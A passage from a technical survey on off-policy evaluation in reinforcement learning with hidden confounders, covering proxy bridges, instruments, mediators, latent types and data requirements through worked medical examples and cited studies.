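The solution is h(1) = 0.975 and h(0) = 0.225. These values reproduce the hidden success rates, since patients with U = 1 have an average h of 0.9 × 0.975 + 0.1 × 0.225 = 0.9, and patients with U = 0 have an average of 0.3. Half of all 1,000 patients have W = 1, so the estimated value of always treating is 0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.6, which is the true value.

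Ordinary adjustment does not fully remove the confounding. The success rates among treated patients are 0.884 for W = 1 and 0.485 for W = 0, and averaging them over all patients gives 0.684. Adjusting for both proxies in this way gives 0.643. The bridge values are further apart than the success rates because they correct for the test's errors, which make the two rates more alike.

The action bridge gives the same answer by weighting. Its values are q(1) = 0.781 and q(0) = 5.469, and (327 × 0.781 + 63 × 5.469) / 1,000 is 0.6. If U were observed, the weights would be 1.25 and 5.

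If each proxy matches U with a probability of 0.6, the outcome bridge takes the values 2.1 and −0.9. Their average is still 0.6, but neither value could be a success rate, and small chance differences in the counts have large effects on the estimate. If five of the successes in the Z = 0 row had occurred in the Z = 1 row instead, the estimate would fall from 0.6 to 0.577 with the better proxies and to 0.506 with the worse ones. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is about 0.03 at a reliability of 0.9, little more than if U were in the records. At a reliability of 0.6, it is about 0.32, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.02 to 1.22. Matching the precision of the better proxies would require more than 100 times as many patients.

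### Earlier observations as proxies

Most records lack two measurements made for this purpose, but Tennenholtz and colleagues showed that when a process involves several decisions, its observations can serve instead. The current observation is one proxy, since it is a noisy reading of the current hidden state. The previous observation is the other, because it reflects the previous hidden state, which influenced the current one.

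For a single decision, their formula for the value of always taking action a is

V(a) = P(success | a, Z) × P(W | a, Z)⁻¹ × P(W).

The first factor is a row of success rates, one for each value of Z. The second is the inverse of the matrix of probabilities of each W given each Z. The third is a column of the overall probabilities of W. In the example, multiplying the first two gives the row (0.975, 0.225), which is the outcome bridge. For several decisions, the formula contains one inverse matrix per step and sums over every possible recorded sequence.

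The formula requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and it requires every matrix to have an inverse. The second requirement fails if the hidden states are independent draws, because the previous observation then contains no information about the current state. The memoryless confounders that made the backward recursion for bounds valid can therefore make earlier observations useless as proxies. If a new complication arises before each course of antibiotics, the analyst needs two separate readings during each course.

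Large matrices are also hard to invert accurately from limited data. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore proposed a second model, which separates the recorded state from the hidden variables and adds independent observations of the hidden variables. Its matrices need only as many rows and columns as the hidden variables have values. They tested it in their synthetic medical environment, where the hidden variables are the doctor's mood and how well the doctor thinks the patient looks. Sentiment analysis of the doctor's notes could supply proxies for both. The proxy estimate remained accurate at every level of confounding, using the same simulated episodes from which importance sampling gave wrong estimates. In one atypical environment, however, the matrices were nearly impossible to invert at high levels of confounding, and the proxy estimate became much more variable.

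### A doubly robust estimator for several decisions

Bennett and Kallus extended the matrix formula to continuous observations. The extended formula treats the records from different time steps as independent draws, so estimating it directly means averaging over every combination of episodes. This estimator generally performed very poorly in their tests, and they developed an alternative that averages over the recorded episodes as they are.

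Their method solves a two-proxy problem at each step. The hidden state at step t must have the distribution it would have if π had made all the earlier decisions, so the method reweights the records with the action bridges from those steps. Eₜ denotes the action that π would take at step t, and Aₜ denotes the action the clinicians took.

1. Estimate the action bridges q from the first step to the last. At each step, keep the episodes in which every earlier action matched π, and weight them by the product of the earlier bridges.
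2. Estimate the outcome bridges h from the last step to the first, starting with the last reward as the target Y_H.
3. After each outcome bridge, compute the target for the step before:

Yₜ₋₁ = Rₜ₋₁ + Σₐ hₜ(Wₜ, a) + qₜ(Zₜ, Aₜ) × [1(Aₜ = Eₜ) Yₜ − hₜ(Wₜ, Aₜ)].

Here 1(Aₜ = Eₜ) equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. With R₀ set to zero, the average of Y₀ is the estimate of V(π).

This has the same form as ordinary doubly robust estimation, with bridges in place of the regression and the weights. In the antibiotics example, suppose the analyst has the correct q but wrongly sets h to the confounded success rate of 0.78 for everyone. The correction then averages 0.6 − 0.78 = −0.18, which brings the estimate back to the true value of 0.6. The ordinary correction used confounded weights and moved the estimate away from the true value.

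The choice of proxies limits which policies the method can evaluate. The action-side proxy must be independent of the action π would take, given the hidden state, so in general π cannot use that proxy. Bennett and Kallus give three valid choices:

| Action-side proxy | Outcome-side proxy | What the policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| Previous observation, action and reward | Current observation | Current observation only |
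| Observation from k steps ago | Current observation | Everything recorded since then |
| One part of the current observation | The other part | Everything except the first part at any step |

The second choice allows policies with some memory, but an observation distant in time may be only weakly related to the current state. The third suits records that include measurements that will be unavailable when the policy is used, such as tests given only for a study. Shi and colleagues similarly allow a policy to use the recorded history as long as it leaves out one initial observation. They do not know how to identify the value of a policy that uses every observation.

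Bennett and Kallus tested the method on a sepsis simulator with three decisions. For a quarter of the patients, the records always showed "not diabetic", even if the patient had diabetes. The behaviour policy was the best policy for the full state, mixed with 10% random actions. The evaluation policy was the one that looked best to an analyst who ignored the missing information. In each of 50 repetitions, Bennett and Kallus estimated its value from 10,000 episodes, using the previous and current diabetes readings as proxies alongside the other vital signs.

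| | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy method | −2.459 | 0.182 |
| Standard model, ignoring confounding | −1.261 | 0.054 |
| True value of the evaluation policy | −2.275 | |
| True value of the behaviour policy | −1.799 | |

The standard model wrongly ranked the new policy above the behaviour policy every time, and the proxy method never made this error. The proxy result depended on combining estimates from 81 settings of the method. Bennett and Kallus discarded estimates outside the range of observed rewards and took the median of the rest. The best single setting had a standard deviation of 0.597 and ranked the policies correctly only 82% of the time.

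The simulation also does not meet the paper's sufficient condition for bridges to exist. It has 2,880 hidden states but only 1,440 possible observations, and diabetic patients whose diagnosis is missing have the same diabetes reading as patients without the disease. This may explain part of the remaining bias of −0.18.

### Learning bridges through a minimax game

With two binary proxies, finding a bridge means solving two equations. With continuous measurements, there are infinitely many equations, one for each value of Z, and ordinary regression does not solve them. Regressing the outcome on W among treated patients estimates the average outcome at each W, which in the example gives 0.684 again.

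Shi and colleagues turn the search into a game between two functions. For a single decision with action a, the outcome bridge must satisfy

E[(Y − h(W, a)) × f(Z)] = 0 for every function f, among patients who received a.

One player chooses the h whose worst violation is smallest. The other chooses the f that makes the violation as large as possible, with a penalty on large values of f. In the example, a function that equals 1 for Z = 1 and 0 otherwise, and a second function with those values swapped, give exactly the two equations above.

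For a process that continues indefinitely, they use what they call a value bridge and a weight bridge. Let O⁻, O and O⁺ be the previous, current and next observations, and let γ be the discount factor. The value bridge v must satisfy

E[{(R + γ Σₐ v(a, O⁺)) π(A | O) − v(A, O)} × f(A, O⁻)] = 0 for every f.

In this proxy version of the FQE equation, the previous observation replaces the hidden state, and the next step's bridge gives the value of what follows. Given the hidden state and action, the weight bridge averages to w(S) / b(A | S), where w compares how much discounted time π spends in state S with how often S appears in the data. A second game estimates the weight bridge. The two bridges can be used separately or combined in a doubly robust estimator.

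In their simplest experiment, the states, observations and actions are all binary. The behaviour policy chooses the action that matches the hidden state with a fixed probability, so there is no confounding when that probability is 50%. The evaluation policy acts at random. Each estimate uses 10,000 episodes of 100 steps.

| Chance that the action matches the hidden state | Standard estimate | Proxy estimate | True value |
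|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7.00 | 5.01 | 4.94 |
| 50% (no confounding) | 5.00 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 25% | 3.01 | 5.07 | 5.03 |

The standard estimate is off by about 40% when the data are confounded. In a second experiment with a continuous state, Shi and colleagues varied the observation noise. The standard method did about as well as the proxy method when the noise was small, because a nearly accurate reading of the state leaves little confounding to remove.

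### Continuous actions and learned models

These methods assume a short list of possible actions. Dividing a dose into a few wide bands introduces bias, while many narrow bands leave too few records in each. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, avoid the bands by making the dose an input to the outcome bridge, which they call a Q-bridge. It satisfies

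E[Q(Oₜ, Wₜ, Aₜ) − Rₜ − γV(Oₜ₊₁, Wₜ₊₁) | Oₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Aₜ] = 0,

where V(O, W) is the average of Q(O, W, a) over the doses that π would choose. The previous observation and action form the action-side proxy, and W is a separate outcome-side proxy. Unlike in Shi and colleagues' model, the behaviour policy may respond to the current observation as well as the hidden state. Li and colleagues also replace the game with a single minimisation by restricting the second player to a class of smooth functions for which the best reply has a formula.

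Finding a suitable W may be harder than solving the equation, because W must not influence the action except through the observed and hidden states. For medical data, Li and colleagues suggest the choice of doctor or hospital, but doctors differ in how readily they prescribe. For a study of families in which the action is time spent together, they suggest housing, working environment and education, but a demanding job limits time at home.

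Other methods first learn a model of the process and then simulate the new policy in it. One method by Venkatesh and Malikopoulos uses proxies to correct the model's rewards but leaves its transitions as the behaviour policy produced them, so it cannot remove errors like the one in Rawat's engine example, where confounding distorted the transitions. Their *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method by Hong, Qi and Xu that corrects both, using separate bridges for rewards and for the next observation.

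Estimating these bridges takes two stages. The first estimates how the proxies depend on the recorded history, and the second uses that estimate to fit the bridge. Running both stages on the same records can carry the first stage's chance errors into the second, so the earlier method used half of the data for each stage. Cross-fitting divides the data into several parts. For each part, it runs the first stage on all the other parts and evaluates candidate bridges on the part left out. In a simulated process with two steps and a hidden binary factor, cross-fitting reduced the mean squared error in predicting the next observation from 0.175 to 0.096 with 120 records, and from 0.077 to 0.025 with 1,920. The experiment did not measure errors in policy values, and the paper leaves a bound on those errors to future work.

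### Which assumptions can the data contradict?

An analyst can check directly from the data whether two proxies are too weakly related. For binary observations, Tennenholtz and colleagues' matrices have inverses if, for every action, the probability that the current observation equals 1 depends on the previous observation. In the antibiotics example with a reliability of 0.9, W equals 1 for 88% of treated patients with Z = 1 and 35% of those with Z = 0. With a reliability of 0.6, the figures are 57% and 55%, and 500 treated patients are too few to distinguish that difference from chance.

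Data can also show that the hidden variable U has more values than the analyst assumed. Under the independence conditions, the rank of the matrix of probabilities of W given Z (its number of linearly independent columns) cannot exceed the number of values of U. If both proxies have three values and the rank is 3, U cannot be binary. A rank of 2 would not prove that U is binary, because the proxies may not distinguish all of U's values.

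The observable equations may also have no solution. With two binary proxies and an invertible matrix, a solution always exists, so the equations cannot test the assumptions. If Z had three values and W two, there would be three equations in two unknowns, and a clear inconsistency among them would show that at least one assumption is false.

Agreement between the outcome-bridge and action-bridge estimates is not evidence that the proxies are valid. With unlimited data, the two estimates are equal whenever both observable equations have solutions, even if the proxies are invalid. Double robustness protects against errors in estimating one of the bridges but doesn't protect against a bad proxy.

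The consequences of a bad proxy depend on which condition it violates. If clinicians read the crew's note Z and treat accordingly, the estimate remains correct, because an action-side proxy is allowed to influence the action. The table below shows what happens if the laboratory test W comes back early and clinicians use it, along with two other violations. In the early-test case, a favourable result raises the probability of treatment by 0.1 or 0.5, while the overall treatment rates stay at 0.8 for U = 1 and 0.2 for U = 0. All figures assume unlimited data and a reliability of 0.9.

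| Situation | Always treating | Never treating |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proxies | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| W raises the chance of treatment by 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| W raises the chance of treatment by 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Half of each proxy's errors also occur in the other | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Both proxies measure an unrelated hidden trait | 0.78 | 0.42 |

When the test strongly influences treatment, the method overcorrects and makes a harmless drug look harmful. An analyst can detect this error from the records, because the estimate of 0.73 for never treating is above Manski's upper bound of 0.71, which holds for any hidden variable. The other invalid estimates all lie within Manski's bounds. An analyst who knows that clinicians saw the test could use it as the action-side proxy and look for another measurement for the outcome side. Alternatively, the analyst could adjust for the test as an ordinary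 recorded variable and find two new proxies.

Two measurements are likely to share errors when they come from the same person or device. The method then wrongly counts part of the shared error as information about U and removes too little of the bias. If the measurements shared every error, the second proxy would add nothing, and the estimate would be 0.684, the same as with ordinary adjustment for one proxy.

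### What the method estimates when completeness fails

Suppose the crew's note is pure noise and W still has a reliability of 0.9. The two equations for the outcome bridge then reduce to one:

0.74 h(1) + 0.26 h(0) = 0.78.

Infinitely many pairs of bridge values satisfy the equation. The true bridge, 0.975 and 0.225, gives a policy value of 0.6, but a constant bridge of 0.78 also satisfies it and gives 0.78. Other solutions give policy values above 1. The average of q(Z) is the same for both values of U, so no true action bridge exists, and the alternative guarantee from Shi and colleagues does not apply either.

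Software will usually return a single number anyway. Many estimators add a penalty that favours small or smooth bridges, and this penalty then determines the answer. If the penalty minimises the average squared bridge value among treated patients, it selects the constant 0.78, which gives the confounded estimate again. Results that change greatly with the penalty are a warning sign. Stable results are less informative, because similar penalties could all favour the same wrong solution.

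Completeness can also fail without producing multiple solutions. In the last row of the table, both proxies measure a trait unrelated to the complication, such as a harmless genetic variant. The proxies are strongly related, the matrix has an inverse, and the equations have exactly one solution, but the estimate is still 0.78. Checking that the matrix has an inverse can show that the proxies share a hidden cause, but not that this cause is the confounder. If two hidden factors influence treatment and recovery and the proxies measure only one of them, the method removes the confounding from that factor and leaves the rest.

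## What other structure lets the value be recovered?

Two proxies can identify a policy's value because the analyst knows where each measurement comes from. Other knowledge can serve the same purpose, such as what prompted an action, how the action takes effect, or how long a hidden trait lasts. A log that contains the confounder can also serve, even though the new policy cannot use the confounder.

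### Instruments

An instrument is a recorded variable that affects the action but has no other link to the outcome. In *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Cai and colleagues (2023) require it to be related to the action and independent of everything else that affects the outcome.

In the antibiotics example, suppose the hospital's computer shows a sepsis reminder for a random half of patients (Z = 1). With the reminder, clinicians treat 90% of patients without the complication and 30% of those with it. Without the reminder, they treat 70% and 10%, so the average treatment rates for the two groups are still 0.8 and 0.2. The reminder raises the overall treatment rate from 0.4 to 0.6, but the success rate is 0.6 either way. This comparison is free of confounding because the reminder is independent of the complication.

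Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, turn such comparisons into policy values. Let p₁ and p₀ be the treatment rates with and without the reminder, and let π be the rate under the evaluation policy. For a single decision,

V(π) = c(1) E[r | Z = 1] + c(0) E[r | Z = 0],

where c(1) = (π − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) and c(0) = (p₁ − π) / (p₁ − p₀).

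For the policy of always treating, the weights are 3 and −2, and the value is 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6. One weight is negative because neither group received treatment as often as the policy requires, so the formula extends the line through the two groups. Adjusting for the reminder in a standard regression, as if it were an ordinary recorded variable, gives 0.79, slightly worse than the original 0.78.

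For several decisions, the recursion applies the same weights at each step:

Vₜ(s) = Σ_z c(z | s) Σₐ P(a | z, s) Qₜ(s, z, a),

where Qₜ(s, z, a) is the average of the reward plus the next state's value among records with that state, instrument and action. Xu and colleagues prove that this gives the true value for two actions and a two-valued instrument if the confounder is memoryless and the instrument is valid at every step. They also need the hidden variable not to change the size of the action's effect, either on the reward or on the average next state. If the value is not linear in the state, the recursion seems to need more than this, because the action's effect on the average value of the next state must not depend on the hidden variable either.

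Their doubly robust estimator needs a correct model of how the instrument shifts the action. It also needs either a correct Q function or correct models of both the instrument's probabilities and the density ratio between the states that π visits and those in the records. In a simulation with up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, its error fell as the number of episodes grew, while standard methods stayed biased even when the state included the instrument.

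The method is most likely to fail because the reminder does something besides prompt antibiotics. If it also led nurses to check patients more often, and this raised the success rate by 0.05, the formula would give a value of 0.75 for always treating and 0.50 for never treating. A drug with no effect would appear to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points, because the formula divides the extra 0.05 by 0.2, the reminder's effect on the treatment rate. A weak instrument also magnifies chance differences. With 1,000 patients, the standard error for always treating is about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the confounded estimate. If the reminder raised the treatment rate only from 0.49 to 0.51, the standard error would be nearly 0.8.

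A hidden variable that changes the action's effect may cause only a small error. Suppose antibiotics raise the success rate from 0.3 to 0.5 for patients with the complication and do nothing for the rest. Always treating is then worth 0.70, and the formula gives 0.67. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, the action raised the chance of a reward in the same state by either 0.15 or 0.23, depending on the hidden variable, but the estimator's bias stayed small.

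Xu and colleagues analyse real data from an advertising campaign for a mobile app. For each chance to show its advertisement to a user, the company decided at random whether to bid. The bid is the instrument, showing the advertisement is the action, and a download is the reward. Rival companies' bids are the hidden variable. Randomisation makes the instrument independent of rivals' bids, and a bid probably affects downloads only through what the user sees. The condition on the size of the effect is harder to defend. When the company loses the auction, the user may see a rival's advertisement and download the rival's app, so the benefit of winning depends on who else was bidding. Xu and colleagues defend the other conditions for this campaign but not the one on effect size.

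For privacy reasons, Xu and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator fitted to the company's data. The instrumental estimator had almost no bias, while the standard methods substantially underestimated the value. But they computed the true value by simulating 100 million episodes and weighting them with the same function c. The test therefore checks that the estimator converges to the value the formula defines, but it could not have detected an error in the formula's assumptions.

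### Recorded mediators

A mediator is a variable through which an action takes effect. Judea Pearl's front-door criterion, published in 1995, uses one to remove confounding. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) gives the example of seat-belt laws, which work by changing how many people wear belts.

The criterion has three requirements. The action's whole effect must pass through the mediator. No hidden variable may influence both the action and the mediator. Nor may a hidden variable link the mediator to the outcome once the analyst compares cases with the same action. For a single decision, the value is then

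V(a) = Σₘ P(m | a) Σₐ′ P(a′) E[r | m, a′].

Suppose that in the antibiotics example the action is a doctor's order, and the mediator is whether the patient receives the drug within an hour. The drug reaches 90% of patients with an order within an hour, and 10% of the others through a ward protocol. The complication affects neither percentage. Whether or not the drug arrives within an hour, the success rate is 78% for patients with an order and 42% for those without one. Half of all patients have an order, so the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.6 for both values of m. The formula therefore gives 0.6 for always treating and for never treating. It compares patients who did and didn't receive the drug within an hour among those for whom doctors made the same choice, then averages over the hospital's overall mix of patients.

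Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, extend the formula to processes that continue indefinitely, for a memoryless confounder. Their Q function also depends on the mediator, and the value of a state is

V(s) = Σₘ Σₐ π(a | s) P(m | s, a) Σₐ′ b(a′ | s) Q(s, a′, m).

The evaluation policy determines how often each mediator value occurs, and the blended behaviour policy gives the weights for averaging over a′. An alternative estimator weights each reward by a density ratio for the states and by the mediator's probability under π divided by its probability given the recorded action. The combined estimator is consistent if the mediator model is right and either the density ratio is right or both the Q function and the blended behaviour policy are. If all the models converge fast enough, its confidence intervals have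 the stated coverage in large samples. In simulations, their coverage was close to 95%.

The main application uses data from a ride-hailing company that sometimes offers customers 20% off a trip. An algorithm makes most of these offers, but staff intervene during storms and concerts, and the data do not record these events. The mediator is the final discount on the trip, which also reflects other promotions. Shi and colleagues used one week of orders from one city to compare two policies. The first offers the discount to half of all customers at random. The second offers it to 70% of customers in areas with a large surplus of drivers and to 30% elsewhere.

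| Method | Estimated advantage of the second policy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator method | 0.63 | 0.03 to 1.23 |
| Standard doubly robust method | −0.96 | −2.07 to 0.14 |

The authors had expected the second policy to do better, and they take the result as support for their method. The evidence is weak, because the two intervals overlap, one of them barely excludes zero, and the paper reports no trial that could show which policy is better.

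The mediator assumption could fail here if staff adjust the other promotions in response to the same storms and concerts. In the hospital example, suppose the drug arrives promptly after an order for 95% of patients without the complication but 70% of those with it. The estimate for always treating would still be 0.60, but the estimate for never treating would fall to 0.49, so the drug would appear to help.

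The method captures only the part of an action's effect that passes through the mediator, so a direct effect causes a different error. If an order also made nurses more attentive and raised the success rate by 0.1 no matter how quickly the drug arrived, the formula would return 0.65 for both policies, while the true values would be 0.7 and 0.6.

### Hidden types that stay fixed

The hidden coin showed that a confounder that never changes can cause very large errors, but also that a long episode can reveal it. Kausik and colleagues call such a variable a global confounder. An unrecorded genetic condition is an example. Their method has four steps:

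1. Choose the number of hidden types, K, and sort the episodes into K clusters according to how the recorded states and actions evolve.
2. Estimate how common each type is from the share of episodes in its cluster.
3. Within each cluster, estimate the policy's value with a standard method. Every episode in a cluster has the same hidden type, so there is no confounding left.
4. Average these values, weighted by how common each type is.

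Suppose each patient in the antibiotics example has many courses of treatment and either has the complication throughout or never has it. Patients without the complication receive treatment in 80% of courses and succeed in 90%, while patients with it receive treatment in 20% and succeed in 30%. An analyst who knew these rates and guessed a patient's type would be wrong 17% of the time after one course and less than 0.5% of the time after ten. In practice, clustering also requires estimating the rates.

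Theorem 7 gives the number of episodes that ensures an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It combines the clustering method with an importance-sampling estimator for problems with S states and A actions. Up to a constant factor, the number must be at least as large as each of these terms:

| Term | What the episodes are needed for |
|---|---|
| K² S N₀ log(1/δ) | Sorting every episode into the right cluster |
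| log(K/δ) / min(ε²/H², p²) | Estimating how common each type is |
| H² τₐ τₛ S A log(K/δ) / ε² | Estimating the policy's value within the clusters |
| τₐ H / d | Observing every state that the policy would reach |

N₀ depends on how different the types are and on how rare the rarest is, and p is the share of episodes with the rarest type. The coverage ratios τₐ and τₛ are the largest factors by which π makes an action and a state, respectively, more likely than the behaviour policy does. The lowest frequency in the records of any state that π would reach is d. Rare types require much more data. If one of two types makes up 1% of patients, the second term alone is about 37,000 for δ = 0.05, before the constant.

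The theorem also requires long episodes. Their length must exceed a multiple of the mixing time times the logarithm of the number of episodes. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. Kausik and colleagues prove that any method needs episodes at least on the order of the mixing time, so an analyst cannot make up for short episodes by adding more patients. For every pair of types, there must also be some state and action, common under both, after which the next state has a different distribution.

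They tested the method on a sepsis simulator after hiding each patient's diabetes status. The behaviour policy used that status, and the evaluation policy averaged the behaviour policy's action probabilities with and without diabetes. The clustering step did not use glucose readings, because they would have revealed which patients had diabetes. The method clearly outperformed ordinary FQE, which ignored the confounder. It generally did better with the paper's own clustering algorithm than with a standard one started from random guesses.

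The test favours the method in two ways. Results for the choice of clustering algorithm come from episodes of up to 60 steps, whereas the sepsis episodes of Namkoong and colleagues last at most five. Exact values required too much computation, so the "true" values were FQE estimates from data with known diabetes status. The test therefore mainly measures the error that clustering adds.

With real patients, clustering is most likely to fail when a hidden condition develops or resolves during the episode, because a patient who changes type belongs in neither cluster.

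### Hidden variables that change during an episode

When the hidden variable takes a new value at every step, there is no lasting type to discover. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (Bennett, Kallus and colleagues, 2020) handles this case by requiring a latent-variable model as an input. For each combination of state, action and next state, the model gives the probability of each value of the hidden variable. One example is an app that tells people with diabetes when to inject insulin. The data omit meals and exercise, which affect both the injections and blood glucose.

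The method first estimates a density ratio for the states, averaging the unknown action ratios over the model's probabilities. It then chooses a weight for each recorded reward to minimize the weighted average's worst-case error over a wide class of reward functions. The analyst does not need to model how the hidden variable affects the reward. The estimate converges to the true value if the errors in the density ratio and the latent-variable model shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

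Drawing a random value of the hidden variable for each record from the same model, and then treating it as observed, does not remove the bias. Bennett and colleagues gave competing methods values drawn this way, and their estimates remained biased even when the model was perfect. In the antibiotics example, each treated patient has U = 1 with probability 0.8, but labelling a random 80% of them "U = 1" gives both labelled groups a success rate of 78%, so adjusting for the label changes nothing. The balancing weights use differences between records in how probable each hidden value is, so they would also fail if the probability were 0.8 for every treated record.

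The model is hard to obtain. In the two-worlds example, it would have to specify whether the hidden condition is favourable 52% or 48% of the time. That number determines the answer and cannot be learned from the records. Bennett and colleagues do not study how to fit the model, and their main simulations use the true one. They prove that the error grows gradually if the hidden variable depends somewhat on its past values. In simulations on a three-state problem and a 10 × 10 grid, modest departures from independence or small errors in the model did little harm to the estimates.

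Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the hidden variables from the records. They assume that each one is either fixed for a given patient, such as education, or shared by all patients at a given step, such as the weather. With N patients and T steps, they then have N + T hidden values to learn instead of N × T.

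A neural network learns a list of numbers for each patient and another for each step by training to predict both the recorded actions and what followed. The analyst then simulates the new policy for every patient using the learned values. Yu and colleagues bound the error in the average reward per step by four terms. Two come from errors in the learned transitions and the learned hidden values, and both grow in proportion to T. The other two shrink as the numbers of patients and steps increase, provided the effects of the shared variables are not too strongly correlated over time.

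A close fit to the records is not evidence for the assumption. In a linear simulation, a model with a separate hidden value for every patient and step fitted the records best but predicted the policy's value less accurately than the two-way model. On data from about 3,700 intensive-care patients, the two-way model had a prediction error of 0.251 and a standard model without hidden variables had an error of 0.252, a difference well within the margin of error.

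The assumption excludes confounders specific to one patient at one time, such as a new complication, and much medical confounding is of this kind. In a simulation of tumour growth, the method beat its competitors only when no such confounder was present, though in a simpler simulation it tolerated moderate violations. The shared variables also require each step to occur at the same time for every patient. If patients arrive on different dates, their tenth steps fall on different days, and a variable attached to that step cannot represent the weather.

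### Variables in the log that the policy cannot use

Runtime confounding needs no instrument, mediator or model of a hidden variable, because the confounder is hidden only from the new policy and not from the analyst. Besides reweighting the episodes, Kim and colleagues use a regression that includes the variable. At each step, the analyst regresses on the full history hₜ, including U, and then averages over the actions that the restricted policy would choose from its shorter history xₜ:

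Vₜ(hₜ) = Σₐ π(a | xₜ) Qₜ(hₜ, a).

In the antibiotics example, this gives the true value of 0.6. Rawat describes the equivalent calculation with a learned model. This calculation, known as back-door adjustment, estimates the transitions separately for each value of the logged variable, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how common that value is in the current state.

The usual problem of long horizons remains. If the behaviour policy chooses every action with probability at least 0.2, as in the example, the guarantee for learning a policy contains a factor that can grow like 5^H, where H is the number of decisions. For five decisions, 5^H is 3,125.

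Kim and colleagues separate the bias caused by ignoring a variable during analysis from the value lost by withholding it from the policy. In the antibiotics example, ignoring U causes an error of 0.18, but withholding it loses no value because neither action affects recovery. The analyst can estimate the lost value from the log by learning one policy with the variable and one without it on half of the data, then comparing their values on the other half.

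They applied this comparison to a simulator of Alzheimer's treatment with 20,000 patients and five decisions, withholding a cognitive score, four biomarkers and the disease subtype. Making the subtype available to the policy raised the policy's value by 6.05, with an interval from 5.58 to 6.53. None of the other five variables produced a clear gain. Ignoring the withheld variables during analysis made the learned policy little different in quality in this simulator. In a fully synthetic test with stronger confounding, ignoring such variables led to worse policies and to confidence intervals that usually missed the true values.

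This approach fails if the log only partly captures what clinicians knew. A record of U that is sometimes wrong is only a proxy for U, and adjusting for it leaves part of the bias in the estimate.

### What each route requires

| Route | What the records must contain | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A variable that clearly shifts the action | It affects outcomes only through the action and shares no hidden cause with them; the hidden variable does not change the action's effect |
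| Mediator | The step through which the action works | The whole effect passes through it, and the confounder does not influence it |
| Fixed hidden type | Long episodes | The type never changes, how many types exist, and that they evolve differently |
| Latent-variable model | States and actions that carry information about the hidden variable | How the hidden variable relates to them, and that each step brings a nearly independent draw |
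| Two-way deconfounder | Many long episodes on a common clock | Every hidden variable is fixed for a patient or shared by all patients at a step |
| Runtime confounding | The confounder itself, accurately recorded | Decision-makers used no other unrecorded information that predicts outcomes |

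## How much data do the estimates need?

With unlimited records, the methods described so far return a policy's true value, or sharp bounds on it, when their assumptions hold. With a few thousand episodes, their accuracy depends partly on difficulties that exist even when the records contain every relevant variable. These difficulties set a minimum amount of data, and hidden confounding increases that minimum.

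Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, observes that most guarantees in the field have roughly the same form:

episodes needed ≈ coverage × complexity × (a power of H) × 1/ε² × log(1/δ).

ε is the error the analyst will tolerate, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. The coverage factor is large when the records poorly represent what the evaluation policy would do. Complexity is the number of states and actions, or the size of the class of functions that replaces them. Steier offers the formula as a reading aid rather than a theorem, and it does not hold in some of the cases below.

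### Coverage and horizon without confounding

Suppose clinicians toss a fair coin before each of H decisions, so nothing is confounded, and the evaluation policy always treats. The only reward is a 1 for recovery at the end, which has probability 0.6 under that policy. Importance sampling can use only the episodes in which every toss came up "treat", and it gives each of them a weight of 2^H. The variance of the estimate from n episodes is (0.6 × 2^H − 0.36)/n. A standard error of 0.02 then requires the following:

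| Decisions | Share of episodes that match the policy | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 47,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1.5 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.6 billion |

A trial of the policy itself would need 600 patients at any horizon. The number of episodes needed for an off-policy estimate grows with disagreement between the two policies as much as with the horizon. If clinicians chose treatment 95% of the time, an estimate over 20 decisions would need only about 3,300 episodes.

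Regression can avoid the exponential growth because it works one step at a time. In the coin-toss data, half of the records at step 20 show treatment, so the regression for that step can use n/2 records, whatever happened at the other steps. The amount of data it needs depends on how often each combination of state and action appears. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard measure, the concentrability coefficient C. It is the smallest number such that no policy, at any step, makes any combination of state and action more than C times as frequent as it is in the data. To evaluate one policy, an analyst needs this limit to hold only for that policy. Regression's advantage depends on the recorded state being Markov, so it disappeared in the earlier example of a drug that works only while treatment is uninterrupted.

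### Realizability and completeness

When states are too numerous to treat separately, the analyst must choose a class of functions for the regressions, and two conditions on that class matter. Realizability means that the class contains the policy's true Q function. Bellman completeness means that the class also contains every target the regressions could produce: take any function in the class as the next step's value, add the reward, average over the next state, and the result is still in the class. (The completeness condition on proxies is unrelated.)

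Without realizability, the estimate converges to the wrong number, and its distance from the true value is the approximation error. The procedure can also go badly wrong when the class contains the true function but is not complete. A two-state example, of a kind known since the 1990s, shows how. Every patient moves to state 2 at the next step and stays there. Rewards are noise with mean zero, so every true value is zero. The analyst's class contains the functions that give state 1 a value of w and state 2 a value of 2w. The class is realizable because it includes w = 0. Half of the records come from each state, so coverage is good.

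Suppose noise at the last step produces w = 0.01. One step earlier, the target is 0.02 in both states, because everyone moves to state 2. No function in the class takes the same nonzero value in both states, and the best least-squares fit is w = 0.012. Each step back multiplies the error by 1.2, so it is 38 times as large after 20 steps and about 9,100 times as large after 50.

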